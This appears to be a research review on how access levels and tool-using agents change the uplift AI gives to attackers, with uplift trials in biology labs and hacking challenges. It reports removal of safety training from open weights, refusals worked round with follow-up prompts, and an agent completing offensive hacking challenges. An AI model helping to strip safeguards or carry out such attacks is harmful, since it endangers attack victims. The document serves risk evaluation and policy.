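# How tool-using AI agents change the uplift from open weights, API access and restricted access

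## What access levels, uplift and agents are

A large AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, copy it and change it, so the way a developer shares them has lasting effects. A company can choose among several access levels. It can keep a model for its own staff, open it to a few vetted organisations, sell use of it over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for download.

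Access levels matter for safety because some abilities can be used for both good and harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning the difference between what a person can achieve with a system and without it. The system may be a chatbot, which answers questions, or an agent, which runs programs, searches the web and edits files until a task ends.

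### From internal use to open weights

In 2023 people mostly argued about "open" versus "closed" models. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Brammer (2023) proposed seven levels of access instead. At level 0 only the developer has access to the model. At level 1 the developer publishes a technical paper about it. At level 2 outsiders can send queries to the model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and at level 3 they also get some view of its components. At level 4 approved applicants can download the model, at level 5 anyone can, and at level 6 the developer releases every component.

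Brammer's working group rated the risk of malicious use as low at levels 0 and 1, low-medium for queries, medium at level 3, medium-high for both kinds of download and high for full openness. The ratings rest partly on expert judgement, and none were measured. Two events that year support the view that risk rises with openness. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online a week after Meta began taking applications for it, and a research team removed the safety training from a later Llama model for less than $200.

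This gradient sorts models mainly by which parts leave the developer's servers. Developers now also set access according to who the user is, and they move a model from one level to another over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Four access levels cover most cases in practice.

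| Access level | What the user can do | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only access | The developer's staff run the model on company systems; outsiders have no contact with it | The weights, all records of use, and the choice of which staff to admit |
| Restricted access | Vetted people or organisations use the model, often with fewer refusals | The weights, records of use, knowledge of who each user is, and the power to end access |
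| API access | Customers send requests from an app or from their own code; some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples | The weights, logs, filters, rate limits, account bans, and the power to repair or retire the model |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, modify and redistribute the model | No control over existing copies, only licence terms that are hard to enforce |

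The biggest change between rows comes at the last one, open release. Under API access, every request passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can screen, log or refuse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the provider's controls as monitoring, throttling, revoking, patching and retiring. After an open release, users fine-tune the model, strip its safeguards, compress it, merge it with other models and wrap it in agent software, then upload the results for others to alter again. The developer tested the original model, and those tests do not carry over to the altered versions. The developer also cannot undo the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy elsewhere.

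### What it takes to use a download

A published file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether a given person can use it. It divides accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and the length of text it accepts).

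By their figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a reduced 8-bit form required at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. At its original precision and with the longest permitted input, the model needed twelve. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the larger H200 processors, which cost $256,000. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, trained to imitate the large one, could run on a personal computer.

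Most people would never buy the machines, but they can rent them or pay somebody who already has them. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the price of those eight processors would have bought about 230 billion tokens. But open weights are less open when they run on somebody else's service. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a dedicated hosting company knows which models it serves, and that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. Developers have no such option when a model runs on the user's own hardware.

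Skill is the other barrier. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who depend on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round refusals; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams that can fully retrain a model and build agents around it; and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and one group can use another's work. If a professional team strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, an ordinary user needs no special skill to use it, but still needs the hardware to run it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. That seems right as long as nobody hosts the altered version cheaply for everyone else.

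### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting usages: researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has in mind help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. Probabilities give a firmer definition. For a given actor and a given task,

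**uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success at baseline)**

where P(success) is the probability that the actor completes the task and the baseline is what the actor could do without the system. A negative value means that the system got in the way.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide:

**uplift ratio = P(success with the system) ÷ P(success at baseline)**

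The difference and the ratio can rank the same cases in opposite order. If, to use invented figures, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% and an expert's from 40% to 60%, the expert gains more by difference (20 percentage points against 4), but the novice gains more by ratio (5 against 1.5). Estimating expected harm from either measure also requires knowing how many people will try. If a thousand novices and twenty experts each make one attempt, the model adds 40 successes among the novices and 4 among the experts.

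Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare studies that score performance differently. But the ratio is unstable when few unaided participants succeed. If 1 of 100 novices succeeds unaided and 5 of 100 succeed with the model, one more chance success in the unaided group would cut the ratio from 5 to 2.5, but the difference only from 4 percentage points to 3. If no unaided participant succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning sign that the system has enabled people to do something they could not do without it. This warning is useful, but a small trial can produce it by chance, because no successes among 50 people is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%.

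A high baseline, by contrast, limits how large the ratio can be. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so an actor who already succeeds more than one time in five can never show a fivefold gain, however much the model helps. If a study reports both baseline and assisted success rates, readers can calculate either measure.

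Very low baselines are common because harmful projects tend to have many steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a cyberattack as a series of tactics, each of which either succeeds or fails, and represents AI help as a higher chance of success at particular tactics. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker succeeds at each one half the time, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If AI help raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, the whole attack works about 17% of the time. The chance of success grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step and by a factor of more than 5 for the whole attack.

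### Two baselines and marginal risk

Both formulas depend on what the actor has without the system. One common choice is the internet and a search engine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave one set of participants a model and the other a conventional search engine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly takes attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. Such comparisons measure how much more people can do with AI than with older tools.

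The alternative baseline is the best model the actor can already use. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used this baseline to assess gpt-oss, the company's open-weight release of August 2025. They compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This comparison is relevant to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools allow.

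Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose, in another invented example, that an actor succeeds 5% of the time with a search engine, 18% with the best existing model and 20% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over search and 2 percentage points over the existing model. A newspaper could report the first figure and a developer the second from the same trial.

An existing model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that the actor can get help from it. A closed model contributes little to the baseline for a request it reliably refuses, but a lot if its safeguards are easy to bypass. This is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, and ask analysts to examine how well their defences work. Small increases can accumulate, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. If ten releases each added 2 points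 over the one before, each would look harmless by comparison, but together they would add 20 points. Partly for this reason, experts dispute which baseline to use for release decisions.

### The agent loop

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Most agents are a simple combination of a language model, which only turns text into more text, and ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds back the results. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

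For example, a shopkeeper might ask an agent to find out why the shop's twelve monthly sales files add up to more than the bank received.

1. The scaffold sends the model the question and a description of two tools, one that lists files and one that runs short programs. The model's output is a request to list the files, and the scaffold returns twelve names.
2. The model writes a program to add up the sales. The scaffold runs it, and it crashes, because the July file uses commas where the others use decimal points.
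3. With the error message now in its input, the model writes a corrected program. This one runs and reproduces the shopkeeper's total.
4. The model writes another program to look for repeated entries and finds one sale that appears twice in October.
5. A recalculation without the duplicate matches the bank's figure.
6. The model writes a short explanation and ends the task.

The model rereads the whole record at every step, and the record keeps growing. If it starts at 2,000 tokens and gains 1,500 each time, the model has read 34,500 tokens in total by the end of the sixth step. A budget of 10,000 tokens would have run out during the third step, with the July error still in place, and the shopkeeper would have concluded that the agent could not do the job.

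The same model in a plain chat window could have written all of those programs, but the shopkeeper would have had to run them, copy back the error message and know what to ask next. An agent does that work, so it may most help people who could not have done it themselves. It also makes the person's contribution harder to separate from the AI's when measuring uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, partly to catch cases in which a person merely relays the model's answer. With a capable agent, relaying may be all the person needs to do.

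A statement about uplift should therefore specify the access level, tools and budget, as well as the model and the actor. Vaccaro and colleagues list conditions that can change the result, including the user's practice with the model, the scaffold, the computing power spent on each answer and any fine-tuning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accordingly treats a single study as evidence about one configuration. A complete statement might describe a student with one college biology course who uses a particular model through a public API, with web search and a million tokens per attempt. It would compare that student's success at a stated task with the success of similar students who have only a search engine. The uplift may change without a better model if the student downloads the same model and removes its refusals, or adds a scaffold that runs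 code.

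## Trials that measure uplift with human participants

Uplift is the difference between success rates with and without AI. Nobody can measure both in the same person under the same conditions, because someone who tries a task with a search engine has learned something by the time they try it again with AI. Researchers therefore use randomised controlled trials, as in drug testing. They assign people to groups at random, give one group the AI and compare how many in each group succeed. If the groups are large enough, they will have fairly similar talent and experience, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the AI.

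### How an uplift trial works

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

1. The team recruited 153 people to stand in for an untrained person attempting laboratory work. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.
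2. Every recruit took the same four-hour course in using large language models (LLMs).
3. An independent statistician then used a random procedure to put 76 people in an internet group and 77 in an AI group.
4. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums without posting. Filters blocked chatbots, email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that stop dangerous exchanges) switched off.
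5. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.
6. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups together, so the people who measured them could not tell who had used AI. This blinded grading keeps the graders' expectations out of the scores.
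7. The team had registered its primary outcome in advance. This is the one result that answers the trial's main question, here whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Without such a commitment, researchers who measure dozens of things can pick out a favourable one afterwards.
8. The analysts compared the groups and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the results. Over many repeated trials, ranges calculated this way would contain the true effect 95% of the time.

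### The Active Site results

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group usually did better on individual tasks.

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
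| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. For the core workflow, the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by two and a half.

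The AI group's clearest gain was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, where it also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded. The gap in success rates was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so a single significant result is weak evidence.

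The team also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, but the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

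Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident in its chatbots, while the internet group became more confident that a chatbot would have helped them.

Most forecasters had expected far more success. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results came out, and report them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

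The result changed forecasters' estimates of the risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### What a 6% success rate can hide

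The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, but only about 6% of each group succeeded. At the planned rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The low success rates sharply reduced this chance, known as statistical power. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or 17%, to show a significant advantage on the team's test.

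A standard approximation gives the number of people a trial needs:

**n ≈ 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant 6.18 corresponds to 80% power and a one-sided test for improvement with a 5% chance of a false positive. If p₁ is 6.6% and each group has about 76 people, p₂ must be at least roughly 20% for the trial to have that power. To detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would need about 250 people per group.

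Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled novices' odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point more simply, noting that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it gives little evidence either way about a moderate one.

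Smaller trials provide even weaker evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

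Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials with human participants should focus on how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. For example, during their preparations, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept directing volunteers to a red button on machines that had none.

Developers have often used samples of this size. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people, neither of which gave clear evidence of uplift. A later Anthropic trial showed gains of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4.

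The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. Half used the new Beam model and half used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, so the trial addressed marginal risk. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. Because two people produced the entire Kimi average, the result cannot establish that Beam gives less help.

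### Larger gains at a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found much more uplift with models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices attempted problems solvable entirely at a computer, such as difficult questions about viruses and programming tasks in biology. The trial had eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

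The 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is still a large gain, and some tests showed a larger one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. Experts without AI averaged 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

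AI did not help on a long virology design problem, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Every participant had received the key scientific paper for that problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding the relevant knowledge.

Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Many participants checked the models' answers, which is usually sensible but costs novices marks when they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, so this result may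 be unreliable.

The study also had a less uniform design than the laboratory trial. The ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so what they learned in one condition could carry over into the other. Most of the other 47 did one task each, in one condition.

Unlike the laboratory volunteers, these novices used models with their normal safeguards. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign in their written responses of having trouble getting past the safeguards. For these tasks, the models' refusals did little to reduce uplift.

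### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A model can fully answer a written question, but in a laboratory a person still has to carry out its instructions without contaminating the cells. The scoring also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, while participants in the laboratory study had to complete all three tasks to pass the workflow.

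But a later analysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task suggests that limited manual skill was only part of the problem (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, a purely computational step that models should be good at.

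Sixty of the 77 people got far enough to request materials. In the original analysis, 56 of them counted as having requested the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

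The 41% figure may be too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, part of the 2025 result reflects errors that newer models no longer make. The forecasters who expected only 7% success in a 2026 repeat had not seen this analysis, and their figure may be too low.

### When models, users and baselines change

An AI service may change during a trial, unlike a drug, whose composition stays the same. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, who worked on cybersecurity, described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version.

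If an update reaches some participants before others, they no longer receive the same treatment. If it reaches everyone at once, the groups can still be compared, but the comparison measures the effect of a changing product. This happened in Active Site's trial, where the AI group gained GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a downloaded open-weight model, since their copy stays the same unless they alter it. If they test a model through an API, they need the provider to keep a fixed version available, which is one of the remedies the interviewees proposed.

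Users' skill with AI also changes over time. One interviewee expected a person who had never used AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial with beginners can therefore understate how much a model will help the public a year later. Interviewees suggested measuring participants' skill with AI before the trial or training everyone first. Active Site trained its volunteers, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment.

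The comparison group causes more trouble. A patient who does not receive a trial drug usually cannot get it elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted they occasionally used AI to study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Search engines now include AI answers too, so an "internet only" group represents fewer and fewer people. If researchers update the baseline to include AI, they can miss small increases in uplift that add up over many releases.

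Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may try harder, and people without it may give up sooner, and blinded grading does not prevent either effect.

Trials are also slow. One of the Active Site trial's authors notes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. This would work for models behind an API, because the provider can tighten safeguards if a trial later reveals a problem, but for open weights the trial would have to finish before the release.

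### Novices and experts

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. They may also gain sooner, since a model can help a graduate student past one specific obstacle long before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. If developers wait until novices succeed, the warning comes late. Past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

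The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass death with a pathogen. A country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, while a population of 200,000 with doctorates in biology would contain 0.2 on average. If AI raised the novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add an average of 0.3 successful attacks, more than the 0.2 it would add by raising the experts' chance from zero to certainty.

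By this arithmetic, even a tiny uplift for novices matters, but no affordable trial can detect an uplift of a tenth of a percentage point. The arithmetic also holds only if novices gain something on the complete project, including steps that Active Site left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If novices fail at one of those steps with or without AI, it does not matter how many of them try. Trials with novices therefore cannot settle the question alone, and trials with experts would probably give an earlier warning.

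Trials with experts are harder to run because experts differ widely from one another and are expensive. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, so that each serves as their own comparison. The METR essay adds that success is hard to define when experts attempt something new. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior experience changed the benefit of AI in cell culture and found no evidence that it did, but nearly all their volunteers were near the bottom of the experience scale.

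### From chatbots to agents

Active Site's volunteers asked questions and acted on the answers themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to models with extra tools and software built around them. An agent could have analysed the DNA sequences with suitable software and checked its own choice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents already outperform the median expert on some computer-based biology tasks.

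The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of how much an agent might have helped. If an agent had made the right choice for all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. But only 18% of the AI group managed to produce the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed the whole workflow unless the agent helped with that step too. Chat-based trials therefore probably understate what people can do with agents on digital steps. They are a better guide to physical steps, which people still have to do by hand.

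Trials that give people agents have mostly studied ordinary work. In early 2025, METR started with a trial of 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. It randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it. Results like this are one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term, since the word implies an improvement.

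In a follow-up with newer tools, by contrast, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both intervals included no change. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they may be the ones who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

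Without a comparison group, researchers have to guess what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken an unaided engineer. The estimated time savings for the seven staff members involved ranged from 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, and the true gain is probably much smaller, because people give agents tasks that suit agents and some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Self-reports are no more reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median reported speedup was threefold, but METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged such gains before, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

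A newer design gives every participant AI and the same task, so nobody can choose a task that suits AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like the Beam trial, the pilot compares a newer model with an older one.

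The largest of these trials gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than a comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers. In the comparison group, 35% used AI for data analysis, against 42% of those with free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people an agent, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of using one. Six months is also a short time to complete a research paper. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Active Site laboratory, where AI helped people through the early steps but they did not finish more projects.

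None of these studies separates what the agent adds from what the model behind it adds. To do so, researchers have to compare a chatbot and an agent on the same tasks. Most evidence of that kind, including a trial by RAND, comes from studies of hacking.

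## The same hacking tasks with a chatbot and with an agent

RAND gave the same set of hacking challenges first to people using chatbots and then, a few months later, to an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned the first test, a randomised trial, to learn how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported little clear benefit. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published four weeks later, reported that the agent had solved every challenge.

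### What people achieved with chatbots

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and half of the 157 participants had AI. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, a few of them in cybersecurity. The models were among the best of the time and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants had eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string as proof. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

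Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would be worrying if it were real, but the trial was too small to show whether it was. Suppose 20% of novices could finish the easiest chain unaided. A trial would then need about 96 novices with AI and 96 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38% with the usual two-sided test. RAND had about 78 people with AI in total, and only some were novices. On the harder chains, as in Active Site's laboratory, so few people succeeded that completion rates are not very informative.

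Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their performance equally at every step. If so, chatbots may do more to create new attackers than to improve existing ones.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. These figures compare only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the speed-up for any given novice would be larger than 2.2 times.

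The models' refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-up messages. The safeguards at least delayed this group, though a delay matters less to a criminal who has weeks than to a volunteer who has eight hours.

### What the agent achieved

For the re-test, RAND ran the challenges with Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when a program hung.

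Both models were on general sale, so RAND needed only ordinary API access. Much of the public discussion that spring was instead about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that technically skilled people using chatbots had failed to carry out. They also expect unskilled attackers to be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they cannot already.

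That reading is plausible, but no novices took part in the re-test. RAND's researchers ran the agent, and they could tell a hung program from a slow one. Installing the software would also stop some novices, although a chatbot can talk them through it.

The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so it did not have to carry out the whole attack. This also suggests that if a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, an agent may be able to use what the earlier intruder left behind.

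### Why taking over the steps matters

Someone using a chatbot to attack a computer has to type in each command it suggests and paste back the result. An agent's scaffold does this for them.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) records how 41 competitors, mostly undergraduates, did this copying in a 24-hour university CTF. They had a chat assistant with a choice of three Claude models. Most said beforehand that they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest, the median time between receiving a command and sending back its output was 23 seconds, and competitors rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the logs and concluded that these users were mostly passing text between the AI and the computer.

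Beginners also made the model less useful, often by leaving out information it needed, and 91% of the refusals were in the logs of people with little AI experience. One competitor asked directly for a target's social security number, and the model refused. Agents running on the same models did not have these difficulties. The wording of requests may therefore have caused some of the refusals in RAND's trial, and wording matters less when the model generates the intermediate steps itself.

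Small improvements at each step have a large effect on a long attack, as the five-step example earlier showed. For n independent steps that each succeed with probability p,

**P(whole attack succeeds) = pⁿ**

With ten steps, a 90% chance at each gives a 35% chance overall, while a 99% chance at each gives 90%.

A change of interface alone could produce that jump. If a model's advice is right 99% of the time and a user carries it out correctly 91% of the time, together they succeed at about 90% of steps, and so at about 35% of ten-step attacks. An agent that carried out the same advice without error would succeed at about 90% of those attacks. An agent can also recover from mistakes. If each try at a step has a 90% chance of success, allowing a second try raises the chance to 99%.

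Real steps are not fully independent. Tang and colleagues saw agents retry the same wrong approach until their budget ran out, and in such cases another try adds very little. Under the same formula, better models could also explain RAND's results. If they raised the chance of success at each step from 70% to 99%, the chance of completing ten steps would rise from 3% to 90%, even if people kept using chatbots.

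### Separating the model from the interface

RAND changed the model and the interface at the same time, so its two tests fill only two of four possible cells.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 models** | RAND's trial: almost nobody completed the harder chains | No RAND test |
| **2026 models** | No RAND test | RAND's re-test: every challenge solved in under an hour |

A better experiment would randomly assign novices to one of the four cells or to a fifth group working without AI. Everyone would have the same challenges and time limit, and freshly reset target machines so that no one could benefit from an earlier attempt. Researchers would also run each agent without human help to see what the novices contributed.

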